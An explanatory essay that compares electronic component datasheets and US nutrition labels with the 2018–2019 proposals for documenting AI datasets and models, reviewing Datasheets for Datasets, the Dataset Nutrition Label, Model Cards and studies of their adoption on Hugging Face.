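# Component Datasheets as the Model for Documenting AI Datasets and Models

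## Component datasheets and food labels before 2018

A component datasheet is a document in which the manufacturer of an electronic part lists the part's limits, tested characteristics and recommended uses. Engineers consult it to find out whether the part will survive and work in a particular circuit, while shoppers use food labels to compare what two products contain. In 2018, Datasheets for Datasets, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposed that people who assemble data for machine learning write a comparable document for every dataset. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed Model Cards, short documents about trained models, and Sarah Holland and colleagues based their Dataset Nutrition Label on the nutrition panel on packaged food.

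### The parts of a component datasheet

A component datasheet usually opens with a page of headline features and suggested applications. The pin list, limits and measured characteristics follow, then example circuits, package drawings and legal notices. The tables of limits and characteristics matter most. Texas Instruments' *OPA561 High-Current, High-Speed Operational Amplifier*, first issued in January 2001 and revised in October 2023, shows how they fit together. An operational amplifier is a chip that enlarges a voltage signal, and the OPA561 can deliver up to 1.2 amperes, enough to drive a laser diode or a valve actuator.

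The specifications begin with the absolute maximum ratings, the limits beyond which the part may suffer permanent damage. For the OPA561, Texas Instruments sets limits of 16 V for the supply and 150 °C for the junction temperature (the temperature of the silicon inside the package). No input may go more than 0.5 V above the positive supply or 0.4 V below the negative one. *Absolute Maximum Rating*, a guide for engineers from the distributor Newark, explains that a device can tolerate these values but should not operate at them.

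The recommended operating conditions are the range within which the manufacturer expects the part to perform as specified. For the OPA561, they are a supply voltage of 7 V to 16 V, nominally 15 V, and a junction temperature of 0 °C to 125 °C. Together, the two sets of limits define three zones.

| | Inside the recommended range | Outside it, within the absolute maximum | Beyond the absolute maximum |
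|---|---|---|---|
| Junction temperature | 0 °C to 125 °C | 125 °C to 150 °C, or below 0 °C | above 150 °C |
| Supply voltage | 7 V to 16 V | below 7 V | above 16 V |
| What to expect | performance as specified | possible loss of function or performance, possibly a shorter life | possible permanent damage |

The recommended maximum supply voltage and the limit above which damage can occur are both 16 V, so any voltage above the recommended range can damage the component. Elsewhere in the same datasheet, Texas Instruments gives the recommended range as 7 V to 15 V, which is safer to design to.

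Junction temperature depends on the equipment around the chip, so the designer has to calculate it. If T<sub>A</sub> is the temperature of the surrounding air, P<sub>D</sub> the power that the chip turns into heat, and θ<sub>JA</sub> the thermal resistance between the two, then

T<sub>J</sub> = T<sub>A</sub> + θ<sub>JA</sub> × P<sub>D</sub>

Texas Instruments lists a thermal resistance (θ<sub>JA</sub>) of 32 °C per watt for a chip soldered to nine square inches of copper. In air at 40 °C, the chip reaches 104 °C when it dissipates 2 W, which is within the recommended range. At 3 W it reaches 136 °C, between the recommended limit and the absolute maximum. At 4 W the formula gives 168 °C. Without a heat sink, the thermal resistance is 100 °C per watt, and 1 W brings the chip to 140 °C.

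The chip has a protection circuit that switches the output off at about 160 °C, ten degrees above the absolute maximum. Texas Instruments warns that the circuit does not replace a proper heat sink. The company suggests using it to test the finished design, by warming the design under its worst-case load until the chip shuts down and checking that this happens more than 35 °C above the highest surrounding temperature the equipment will face.

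The longest table lists the electrical characteristics, with columns for minimum, typical and maximum values and for the test conditions. The OPA561's offset voltage, a small error at its input, is typically −3 millivolts and at most 20 millivolts in either direction. With no load, the amplifier typically draws 50 milliamperes and at most 60. Unless the table names other conditions, these figures hold for a case temperature of 25 °C and a 15 V supply. Designers need the test conditions to interpret the figures, which shift as the amplifier warms up. The offset typically drifts by 50 microvolts per degree, or 5 millivolts over 100 degrees, and the maximum no-load current rises to 70 milliamperes across the range from 0 °C to 125 °C.

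Manufacturers guarantee the minimum and maximum values by design or by extensive testing, Newark explains. Typical values and most of the graphs describe only the usual unit, as the engineer Jason Sachs warns in a passage reproduced in Boldport's *On better datasheets*. Sachs calls the minimum and maximum figures "practical guarantees even if they're not legal guarantees". Texas Instruments, for instance, supplies its technical data "as is" and disclaims all warranties on it. It also excludes the example circuits from the component specification and leaves customers to decide whether a part suits their purpose. Any warranty on the part itself comes from the terms of sale.

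### Checking a design against the limits

Because the limits are numbers for particular pins under stated conditions, an engineer can check a circuit design against them before the circuit is built. Engineers usually do this by hand, which is slow because a board may carry hundreds of components, some with datasheets of more than 100 pages. *DRCY* (Dumont, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to make a first pass. One example in the paper is a 3.3 V signal driving a 1.8 V input, which can damage the component or cause a malfunction that nobody notices. Ordinary design software can miss this fault because it finds floating pins and short circuits but cannot check whether a connection agrees with the component's datasheet.

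DRCY reads the parts and connections in the design file and groups components that work together, such as a voltage regulator with its resistors and capacitors. It fetches each component's datasheet and extracts the pin functions, absolute maximum ratings, recommended operating conditions and advice on application circuits. A separate model scores the extraction out of ten, with 40% of the weight on pin functions, and the system tries another source if the score is too low. A reviewing model then checks each group pin by pin in several runs, and another model reconciles the findings.

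DRCY checks a ten-page schematic with 50 to 100 different components in less than 20 minutes. Dumont and colleagues work for AllSpice, the company that offers the system, and publish no figures on how many errors it finds, misses or reports falsely, so their paper is better evidence about datasheets than about the software. They can treat datasheets as "the ground truth for the correctness of a design" because the limits are definite enough for a human or automated reviewer to tell when a connection breaks one. By their account, an error found after fabrication typically costs tens of thousands of dollars and causes weeks to months of delay. Much of the system exists only because manufacturers publish their limits as PDFs. In 2013, Boldport, an electronics design business, suggested machine-readable datasheets for this kind of check.

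### Who answers for which variation

A figure such as 16 V is useful only if the manufacturer and the circuit designer agree on what it covers. They need to know whether it applies to the average unit or to every unit, and which of them must allow for a mains supply that runs high. Makers of vacuum tubes, or valves, had three conventions for this. At a meeting in Zurich in 1957, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets world standards for electrical technology, decided to standardise them. The US national committee wrote the first draft, and fourteen countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, voted explicitly for publication. The IEC published the standard in 1961 as *Rating systems for electronic tubes and valves and analogous semiconductor devices*. Semiconductors were then fairly new, and a majority of the national committees wanted the standard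 to cover them too. The standard is nine pages long and still current. In its catalogue, the IEC describes the standard's purpose as improving understanding of the rating systems, especially how they divide responsibility between the manufacturer and the circuit designer.

Some months before the IEC published its standard, the British valve maker Mullard (1960) printed definitions based on the ones the IEC had agreed. The definitions depend on a "bogey" valve, whose characteristics have exactly the published nominal values.

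| Rating system | The limit applies to | Conditions | The manufacturer takes responsibility for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design-centre | a bogey valve | normal | normal variation in supply, components, controls, load, signal, environment and all the valves in the equipment |
| Design-maximum | a bogey valve | worst probable | variation in the valve itself |
| Absolute-maximum | any valve of the type | worst probable | none of these variations |

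The equipment designer is responsible for whatever the manufacturer does not take on, which under the absolute-maximum system is everything. The designer must make sure that no valve of the type exceeds a limit at any time in the equipment's life, even if the supply voltage is high, the room is hot and the neighbouring components are at the edge of their tolerances.

The choice of rating system changes the printed limit. Tube CAD Journal, a publication on valve circuits, found a difference of about 10% between one system and the next. Manuals first listed the 6CB6, an amplifier tube for television sets, with design-centre ratings and later with design-maximum ratings, which were exactly 10% higher. A reader who compares two limits without knowing which rating system each uses can easily mistake a change of definition for an improvement in the product.

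The heading of the OPA561's table still uses the name of the absolute-maximum system. BURLE Industries' *Application Guide for BURLE Power Tubes* (2019) also adopts this system, in the wording of the US electronics industry. BURLE sets its test limits to allow for normal variation between units, so the average tube is often better than its rating. An engineer who tries a few tubes above the maximum may well find that they work. "Avoid this trap!" the company writes, because the next tube of the same type may not work, and the warranty depends on operation within the ratings.

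### Part numbers, status labels and notices of change

A designer also needs to know that a part matches its datasheet. JEDEC, the standards organisation of the semiconductor industry, runs a voluntary registry for this purpose. A manufacturer submits the defining data of a device and pays a fee, and JEDEC assigns a number such as 2N followed by four digits. Under the rules in JEDEC's *Type Registration, Data Sheets*, every device that carries the number meets a recognised minimum specification, whoever makes it. The original sponsor has 60 days from the public announcement to correct an error. Any manufacturer of the device may propose new values later, but a single other manufacturer can block them by objecting. JEDEC does not endorse the products or accept liability for them, so the seller remains responsible for the quality of each delivery.

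Some datasheets describe unfinished products. Dewey's *Product Data Sheet Classifications* explains the labels that the chip maker Allegro MicroSystems uses, in line with a JEDEC publication. The specifications in a Product Preview are only targets. The product may never reach production, and Dewey calls it "extremely unwise" to design from such a sheet. Advance Information accompanies the first prototypes. By the Preliminary Information stage, most limits are set and the part is usually safe to design in. The definitive datasheet gives the long-term production limits that the company warrants. Late in a product's life, the maker may add "Not for New Design" to restrict the product to existing customers. Texas Instruments uses a similar scale for the parts themselves, from PREVIEW to OBSOLETE, and listed the OPA561 as ACTIVE in June 2024.

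Suppliers also promise to warn customers when a product changes. According to Texas Instruments' *Product change notification (PCN)*, the company gives notice of major changes that affect form, fit or function, or that harm quality or reliability. Each notice includes the reason for the change, its expected effects, and the results or schedule of tests on the changed product. In its *Quality Policies*, Altera promises at least 90 days' notice of a change in a product or process. It announces revisions to a datasheet or list of known faults in an information-only advisory, usually with 30 days' notice or less.

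That difference can matter because a revision may change a limit that an existing design relies on. In October 2023 Texas Instruments raised the OPA561's minimum operating temperature from −40 °C to 0 °C. An engineer who had used the previous revision, from 2007, to choose the amplifier for outdoor equipment would have found the unchanged design outside the recommended range. The engineer could at least have found the change in the revision history, which gives a revision letter and a date but no reason.

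JEDEC's *Product Discontinuance* (2011) requires a maker withdrawing a part to allow at least six months from the notice for final orders and twelve for final shipments. Texas Instruments normally allows twelve months for orders and another six for delivery. The current editions of the industry's rules are JEDEC's *Customer Notification Standard for Product/Process Changes by Electronic Product Suppliers* and JEDEC/ECIA/IPC's *Notification Standard for Product Discontinuance*, both dated November 2025.

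### The datasheet as a sales document

Engineers complain that the datasheet is also an advertisement. Boldport, which takes up Dewey's 1998 criticisms, argues that a manufacturer's main aim is to "win the socket", meaning to get an engineer to commit to the part. Marketing staff control the text, and the rule is to "highlight the best and hide the rest". Engineers discover the faults later, when the part is already in the design and switching to another is expensive.

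The OPA561 datasheet is a mild example of this. Texas Instruments advertises a bandwidth of 17 MHz and a slew rate, the speed at which the output can change, of 50 volts per microsecond on the front page. Both are typical values, and the specifications table gives no minimum for either. In the application notes, the company recommends the package for continuous power of 2 W to 4 W, depending on air temperature and heat-sink area. By the formula above, a chip dissipating 4 W on the nine-inch copper area would stay at a junction temperature of 125 °C only if the air were at −3 °C.

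Company rules and buyers' measurements both limit the salesmanship in datasheets. Dewey's rules for Allegro confine promotional statements to the descriptive text on the front page. They also require the table of electrical characteristics to agree with the company's internal manufacturing specifications, since customers use the table for purchasing as well as design. A buyer can also measure a delivered part under the stated test conditions and compare the result with the stated maximum, so printing a false maximum is risky. Omitting the maximum is much safer for the seller, because nobody can show that a particular unit fails a typical value. Dewey's rules also apply to only one company, and Boldport notes that he never specified how Allegro might measure whether it followed them.

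### The US food label

The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 made a standard nutrition panel compulsory on most packaged foods in the United States, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote the detailed rules. Since 1994 the panel, headed Nutrition Facts, has listed the same core nutrients in the same order and units, apart from later revisions, so that a shopper can compare two boxes of cereal. The panel has no equivalent of the absolute maximum rating on a component datasheet.

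The panel relates each amount to a Daily Value, a reference figure for one day's intake, because few shoppers know whether 460 milligrams of sodium is a lot. The Daily Value for sodium is 2,300 milligrams, so a serving with 460 milligrams shows 20%. The Daily Value serves as a daily limit for saturated fat, sodium and added sugars, as the trade publication Ingredients Network explains, and as a target for fibre. The same figure is used for nearly all adults, and it is not a threshold above which harm begins.

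Even so, many people find the panel hard to use. FDA's *Food Labeling* (2025) proposed an additional box for the front of the package, partly for consumers who know little about nutrition. The box would rate saturated fat, sodium and added sugars as low, medium or high. On December 3, 2026, *New Federal Definition of Ultra-processed Foods* (Mayne, 2026) still described the rule as a proposal.

*A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2019) pooled 60 intervention studies from 11 countries, with two million observations. The studies covered labels on packages, menus and supermarket shelves, so the results do not isolate the effect of the Nutrition Facts panel.

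| Outcome | Change with labels | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers' energy intake | −6.6% | −8.8% to −4.4% | 31 |
| Consumers' total fat intake | −10.6% | −17.7% to −3.5% | 13 |
| Consumers' other unhealthy choices | −13.0% | −25.7% to −0.2% | 16 |
| Consumers' vegetable consumption | +13.5% | 2.4% to 24.6% | 5 |
| Sodium in products | −8.9% | −17.3% to −0.6% | 4 |
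| Artificial trans fat in products | −64.3% | −91.1% to −37.5% | 3 |

The largest change was in what producers put into the food, although this finding comes from three studies. Tufts Now's *Front and center* (2018), the university's report on the work, adds that labels had no significant effect on consumers' intake of saturated fat, fruit or whole grains, or on the calories, saturated fat and fibre in products. Dariush Mozaffarian, the senior researcher, pointed out that trans fat and sodium are additives, which producers can remove more easily than the fat or calories that are part of an ingredient. Many of the studies were not randomised, and those in restaurants often followed people for a single meal.

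Newer research on menu labels is less encouraging. *Changes in out-of-home food purchasing following the introduction of England's calorie labelling* found no evidence that compulsory calorie counts changed the calories people bought. It cites a recent Cochrane review that estimated the effect of menu labels at 1.8%, or 11 kilocalories in a typical meal, based mostly on laboratory studies in the United States. It also cites a study of English workplace canteens where purchases did not change but the dishes on offer had slightly fewer calories on average. In the canteens, as with trans fat, labels seem to have influenced suppliers more than customers.

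Shangguan and colleagues saw no consistent difference between types of label, but later evidence suggests that the type matters. *Impact of color-coded and warning nutrition labelling schemes* drew on 134 studies and found that traffic-light colours multiplied the odds of a healthier choice by 1.5 (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 1.87), and warnings about a particular nutrient by 3.61 (2.82 to 4.63). *The estimated impact of mandatory front-of-pack nutrition labelling policies on adult obesity* uses pooled reductions in energy purchased of 6.5% for traffic lights and 12.9% for nutrient warnings. Warnings also give producers a definite target. In Mexico, where warning labels took effect in October 2020, a producer can avoid the label by bringing sugar, saturated fat or sodium below a published cutoff (Salgado, Pedraza and colleagues, 2025, *Product reformulation in non-alcoholic beverages and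 foods*).

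## The three proposals of 2018 and 2019

In early 2018, machine learning had no standard way to document a dataset (the examples a model learns from) or a trained model. All three proposals had appeared within a year. Model Cards, the last of them, borrow a little from both component datasheets and consumer labels.

### Datasheets for Datasets

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that the makers of every dataset answer a set of questions about it, from why they created it to who will maintain it. Developers need this information because a model is unlikely to work well on people or conditions that differ from those in its data, and they often cannot tell what a downloaded dataset contains. The group posted a first draft on 23 March 2018 and published the final version in 2021. In a 2019 revision, they compared a biased dataset to a faulty capacitor,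 whose effects can spread through a whole circuit.

The first draft had a wider scope than its title suggests, covering pretrained models and commercial APIs (online services through which other programs use a company's model) as well as datasets. The later versions deal only with datasets and say less about electronics. The 2019 revision still has a passage on components, next to one on clinical trials, but in the final version the comparison takes up two sentences.

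In the draft, Gebru and colleagues gave four reasons why hardware has datasheets: industry custom, product liability, market forces and the need to understand how a part behaves outside its specification. They had cut the list by April 2019, but it is still useful for judging whether datasets were likely to get datasheets too.

The industry did not yet have a custom of documenting datasets and models. In a small online survey that Holland, Hosny and colleagues (2018) ran for *The Dataset Nutrition Label*, 74% of respondents said their organisations had no explicit best practices for analysing data before building a model.

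Product liability is a weaker reason to write datasheets than it looks, even in electronics. Like Texas Instruments, the capacitor supplier Xicon disclaims any warranty in its datasheet, which the draft's appendix reproduces. The reason is weaker still for datasets because, as Gebru and colleagues admit in the draft, it is hard to trace a failure to a dataset. An engineer can remove a burnt-out amplifier and measure it, but a model's mistake may come from the data, the training method or the way a customer used the model. In 2019 the group listed legal risk among the drawbacks of writing a datasheet, so liability may lead a dataset's makers to write less.

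Market forces work when buyers have a choice. An engineer can reject an amplifier that has no datasheet and buy a competitor's, but a researcher who wants to compare results with earlier papers has to use the same dataset, however poor its documentation. In the final version, Gebru and colleagues suggest that a datasheet lets dataset makers distinguish themselves as transparent, but concede that organisations' incentives will have to change.

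The need to understand behaviour outside the specification applies to machine learning most directly. The 2019 revision cites a test of three commercial programs that classified people's gender from photographs. The programs were almost perfect on lighter-skinned men and wrong on up to 33% of darker-skinned women. A developer would want to know about this weakness before releasing a product. But the makers of a dataset cannot state a limit like the amplifier's 150 °C, because performance also depends on the model and on where someone uses it. They can describe what the data contains and leave the developer to work out the consequences.

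### The questions and an example

The final version has 57 questions in seven groups, counting the "Any other comments?" that ends each group. For the two earlier versions, Gebru and colleagues filled in an example datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of news photographs that the University of Massachusetts released in 2007 for face recognition research.

| Group | Questions | Subjects | An answer for Labeled Faces in the Wild |
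|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 4 | purpose, makers, funders | The purpose is to decide whether two photographs show the same person |
| Composition | 16 | size, errors, subgroups, sensitive data | 13,233 images of 5,749 people |
| Collection process | 12 | methods, dates, workers' pay, consent | Software gathered the pictures from news articles on the web |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | 4 | changes to the raw data | A program found the faces, and an operator removed the false detections |
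| Uses | 6 | past, possible and unsuitable uses | Not for high-stakes tasks such as law enforcement |
| Distribution | 7 | licences, fees, export controls | Anyone can download it, and there is no licence |
| Maintenance | 8 | host, corrections, updates, old versions | The university hosts it and announces changes on a mailing list |

The answer about law enforcement is the most useful one for a developer. It gives an out-of-scope use, which other answers help to explain: 77.5% of the people are male, 83.5% are white and only 1.57% are 20 or younger. Yet the answer to a question about possible harms, in the same group, is that the risk is minimal because "the data was already public". That addresses privacy at best, and ignores the harm that a face recognition system could do to people who are rare in the data.

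Gebru and colleagues did not make this dataset. They chose it partly because its makers had documented it unusually well, but in 2018 they still had to answer "Unknown" for who collected the data and when. The 2018 example also gives two totals for the people pictured, 5,749 in its text and 5,649 in its summary table. The first must be right, since 1,680 people appear in two or more images and 4,069 in one.

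### Changes after tests with companies and lawyers

The draft had a separate section on legal and ethical matters, which included a question about compliance with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Gebru and colleagues then tried the questions with product teams at two large US technology companies. The teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when they were grouped together, and were more likely to answer them when they were spread over the stages of the work. The researchers therefore deleted the section and moved its topics elsewhere. Questions about consent, for example, now come under the collection process. The researchers also reworded questions that invited only a yes or no.

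On the advice of lawyers who reviewed the text, the group removed the questions that asked directly whether a dataset complied with regulations and added factual ones that its makers can answer without making a legal judgement. The makers now state whether they notified the people in the data, and whether those people consented and can withdraw their consent. Readers can use the answers to assess compliance but must draw the legal conclusion themselves, much as a chip maker's customers must decide whether a part suits their purpose.

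The group also at least partly changed its mind about automation. The 2018 draft proposed a survey that would automatically produce a datasheet. From 2019 on, Gebru and colleagues insist that nobody should automate the process, because its main purpose for dataset makers is to encourage careful reflection. They ask makers to read most of the questions before collecting any data, while there is still time to change plans.

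In the 2019 revision, Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet is not "verification or proof of a dataset's composition". The final version omits this sentence, but it doesn't provide for an outside check either. It lists other limits. The makers of a dataset cannot foresee every use, and they may lack the demographic information needed to find a bias, sometimes for privacy reasons. The questions are poorly suited to datasets that change constantly, and answering them always takes time.

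### The Dataset Nutrition Label

Holland and colleagues published their draft in May 2018, two months after the first draft of Datasheets for Datasets. They wanted to give data specialists a quick overview of a dataset's "ingredients" when choosing one, as the Nutrition Facts panel does for shoppers. They copied the panel's typeface and its black-on-white design. Their Label is a web page made of separate modules, of which the prototype has seven. The group considered only tables with fewer than 10,000 rows.

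| Module | Contents | Manual effort |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | file name, format, size, licence, dates, share of missing cells | high |
| Provenance | source, contact details, version history | high |
| Variables | a description of each column | high |
| Statistics | simple statistics for each column | low |
| Pair Plots | distributions of two chosen columns and the correlation between them | low |
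| Probabilistic Model | synthetic data from a statistical model of the dataset | medium |
| Ground Truth Correlations | correlations between a column and outside data, such as a census | medium |

The group built the prototype on Dollars for Docs, a database from the investigative newsroom ProPublica. It lists payments that drug and device companies made to US doctors and teaching hospitals between August 2013 and December 2015. In a sample of 500 rows, the Statistics module shows that the drug Xarelto appears most often and Aciphex least. With Pair Plots, a user can compare payments by state and see that California and New York stand out. The user would then have to adjust for population elsewhere. The Probabilistic Model module estimates how likely a drug with few entries is to attract payments in each state.

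The census comparison is the most ambitious module. It is meant to reveal columns that stand in for something else, as a US zip code often does for race. The module takes the payments in each zip code (x) and a population figure for the same zip code from the 2010 census (y), such as the share of white residents, and calculates the Pearson correlation:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

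Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all zip codes. The result lies between −1 and 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. Holland and colleagues found a slight positive correlation between payments and white zip codes and a slight negative one between payments and rural zip codes. Because these figures describe areas, they cannot show whether companies paid white doctors more. The group presents them only as a starting point for further analysis, and warns that a comparison with flawed reference data can be useless or even harmful.

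The census serves roughly the same purpose as the Daily Value on a food label, but the Label sets no threshold at which a correlation becomes a problem. It also lacks the food panel's fixed list of contents: only the Metadata module is compulsory, so the Labels of two datasets may have little else in common. Holland and colleagues made the other modules optional because datasets differ so much, but this makes datasets harder to compare, and comparison was the reason for copying the food label.

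Holland and colleagues took the opposite view of automation from the later versions of Datasheets for Datasets. Their software fills in as many fields as it can and alerts the user to the rest, and anyone with access to the data can make a Label. Each approach suits a different kind of information. A program can count the people in a dataset more reliably than an author can, as the error about Labeled Faces in the Wild suggests, and anyone who has the data can repeat the count. But a program cannot determine from a table of payments why someone compiled it or whether the people in it consented.

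*The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* (2022), a paper first presented at a workshop in 2020, introduced a new interface after feedback from data practitioners. The reader selects a use and sees the information relevant to it. According to Gebru and colleagues, this version of the label also includes some of the questions from Datasheets for Datasets.

### Model Cards

A well-documented dataset can still produce a model that fails for some of its users. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) therefore proposed the model card, a document of one or two pages that describes a trained model in nine sections. Gebru was one of the group, most of whom worked at Google. They presented the paper at a conference in Atlanta in January 2019, with an example card for a program that detects smiles in photographs.

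| Section | On the card for the smile detector |
|---|---|
| Model details | A neural network from researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, version 1, 2018 |
| Intended use | Cartoon smiles, descriptions for blind people, finding smiling photos; not for detecting emotions |
| Factors | Results by gender and age; skin type, camera and lighting may matter too |
| Metrics | Four error rates with 95% confidence intervals |
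| Evaluation data | The test portion of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photographs |
| Training data | The training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Charts of the error rates for each group |
| Ethical considerations | The faces belong to public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | No data on race or skin type, and only two gender classes |

Mitchell and colleagues cite the electronics industry, with its component datasheets, as an example of an industry that tests its products under varied conditions and reports the results. For out-of-scope uses, which belong under intended use, they say they drew inspiration from "warning labels on food and toys" and similar disclaimers in electronic datasheets. Neither source is the Nutrition Facts panel or the table of absolute maximum ratings. One of their sample warnings, "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens",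 still comes close to a rating, since a token is a word or part of a word and a user can count them. The smile detector's warning about emotions has no such threshold. It is there because the people who labelled the photographs judged only what a face looked like.

### Disaggregated evaluation

The most demanding part of a model card is the disaggregated evaluation, which reports test results for each group or condition as well as the average. Results can be split by camera and lighting as well as by the people in the picture. Mitchell and colleagues also ask for results on combinations of groups, and illustrate the need with a 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges noted that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory jobs, and the case failed, even though the secretaries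 were white and the Black factory workers were men.

The group reports four error rates for the smile detector. In the formulas below, true positives (TP) are smiles the detector finds, false negatives (FN) are smiles it misses, false positives (FP) are unsmiling faces it marks as smiling, and true negatives (TN) are unsmiling faces it classifies correctly.

- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of unsmiling faces that the detector marks as smiling.
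- False negative rate = FN / (FN + TP), the share of smiling faces that it misses.
- False discovery rate = FP / (FP + TP), the share of its "smiling" verdicts that are wrong.
- False omission rate = FN / (FN + TN), the share of its "not smiling" verdicts that are wrong.

The example card defines the last two incorrectly, although the paper explains the false discovery rate correctly elsewhere. The following invented counts show how an average can hide a problem.

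| Invented counts | TP | FP | FN | TN | False positive rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older men | 18 | 12 | 2 | 68 | 15% | 40% |
| Everyone else | 430 | 20 | 20 | 430 | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| All 1,000 photographs | 448 | 32 | 22 | 498 | 6.0% | 6.7% |

Overall, fewer than 7% of the "smiling" verdicts are wrong, and the detector is right about 94.6% of the photographs. For older men, 40% of the "smiling" verdicts are wrong, partly because the detector makes more mistakes on their faces and partly because only 20 of the 100 older men are smiling, compared with half of the other people. If the detector worked as well on older men as on everyone else, their false discovery rate would still be about 16%, because a smaller share of them are smiling. Readers cannot separate these causes using a single error rate, which is a good reason to report several.

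Small groups also make the results less certain. The 40% is based on 30 verdicts, which gives a rough 95% confidence interval of 22% to 58%. Mitchell and colleagues call for confidence intervals because each further division leaves fewer photographs per group.

In their real test, the false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for other groups. Men overall had a higher false negative rate, so the detector missed more of their smiles. The text does not state the rate for older men, but the four kinds of error on the card range from 0.04 to 0.14, so the gap was probably much smaller than in the invented example. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the detector may not suit a diverse audience, and suggest further training with pictures of older men. They could not test the detector by skin type, a known source of errors in such software, because CelebA has no labels for it.

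A second example card shows why each new version of a model needs its own results. It covers a Jigsaw program that predicts whether readers will find an online comment toxic. Mitchell and colleagues tested two versions on artificial sentences that differed only in the group they mentioned. Version 1 performed poorly on sentences with words such as "gay" and "lesbian". Version 5, which the developers had changed to reduce this bias, performed more evenly across the groups. A card for version 1 would have misled users of version 5, just as an old datasheet can mislead an engineer after the part changes.

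Mitchell and colleagues conceded that how useful and accurate a card is depends on the integrity of its maker. They thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that anyone could standardise cards enough to prevent misleading results, deliberate or not. The maker chooses the groups, the metrics and the test data, and can leave out a group on which the model does badly. The paper recommends audits by outsiders, attempts to make the model fail, and better ways for users to report problems. It also asks makers to test on public datasets so that others can check the results, though they would also need access to the model.

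## Use by model repositories and AI developers

The three proposals were voluntary, but several large companies tried them early. By 2021, Microsoft, Google and IBM were piloting dataset datasheets in their product teams, according to Gebru and colleagues. Researchers have since counted the documents that developers publish and studied their contents, but fewer have tested whether the documents change what people do.

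### Company pilots

Google and IBM also developed their own formats. Google published a data card, a lighter version of the dataset datasheet, with its Open Images photographs. In *Data Cards* (2022), Mahima Pushkarna and colleagues, who worked on the format at Google, describe what they learned from more than 20 data cards.

IBM's *FactSheets* (Matthew Arnold and colleagues, 2019) proposed a declaration for AI services, which may combine several models. It was modeled on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states that a product meets a standard. A later IBM procedure starts by asking the people involved what the document should contain, then asks them specific questions at each stage of development. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) describes this procedure and lists Google, Nvidia and Salesforce among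 the companies that adopted model cards, though only for some of their public models.

### Cards on Hugging Face

Most model cards are on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. The site shows each model's README file under the label "Model Card" but, as Bhat and colleagues point out, does not check the file's content or structure.

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined all 74,970 models on Hugging Face as of 1 October 2022. Only 32,111 of them, or 42.8%, had a model card, but these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers searched the cards for keywords, such as "CO2" for environmental impact, to find out which sections were filled in.

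| | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |
| Average length | 191 words | 521 words |

In model cards, developers wrote mostly about how they had built the model and much less about how well it worked or where it failed. Liang and colleagues found performance figures in only 26.9% of evaluation sections, so about 4% of all cards included them. The figures usually covered the whole test set, and the disaggregated evaluation that Mitchell and colleagues had asked for was rare. Only 8.1% of the sections on uses mentioned misuse or out-of-scope uses. The share of cards with a training section was rising, while the shares with limitations and evaluation sections were falling.

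Bhat and colleagues scored model cards by hand against the original proposal, because a keyword search cannot distinguish a useful section from an empty phrase. Their sample included 50 of the 370 Hugging Face models with more than 5,000 downloads a month, as well as cards from elsewhere. Even in this more popular group, most teams did not give enough information for someone to judge whether to adopt the model. The cards were weakest at explaining how the developers had collected the data, what the evaluation figures meant and how they had measured ethical problems.

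Dataset cards show a similar pattern. Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou (2024) analysed 7,433 of them in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had cards with every section suggested by Hugging Face filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets with no downloads. The section on considerations for using the data, which covers biases and limitations, had the least text, about 2% of the total.

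These studies describe a much smaller site than today's. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), by Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg, covered 1.86 million models and traced which ones developers had adapted from others. Over successive adaptations, the models' cards tended to become shorter and to rely more on templates and automatically generated text. An adapted model may therefore have a less detailed card than its parent, even though the adaptation can change its behaviour.

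Information about training data remains scarce even for prominent models that anyone can download. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable releases in August 2026 with the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, which requires enough information about the training data to build a similar system. None of the sixteen developers supplied that information.

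### Effects on downloads and on engineers

The high share of downloads that go to models with cards does not show that cards attract users, because developers of popular models have more reason to write one. Liang and colleagues tested this by adding cards to 42 popular models that had none or only a very short one. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote the cards, which averaged almost 600 words and took about 40 minutes each. The group compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models whose cards it left alone. The estimated effect is

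effect = (change in downloads with new cards) − (change in downloads without them)

Subtracting the second change removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as growth of the whole site.

| Batch | Models given a card | Change with new cards (95% confidence interval) | Change without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week of 7 November 2022 | 26 | +2.2% (−1.5% to +5.9%) | +2.4% |
| Week of 14 November 2022 | 16 | +29.0% (+10.6% to +47.5%) | no significant change |

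The first batch showed no effect and the second showed a large one. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but the holiday, on 24 November, fell within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison models were exposed to the same holiday. The second batch had only 16 models, so a few unusual ones could have produced much of the increase. The experiment is weak evidence that cards raise downloads, and it did not test whether users chose a more suitable model.

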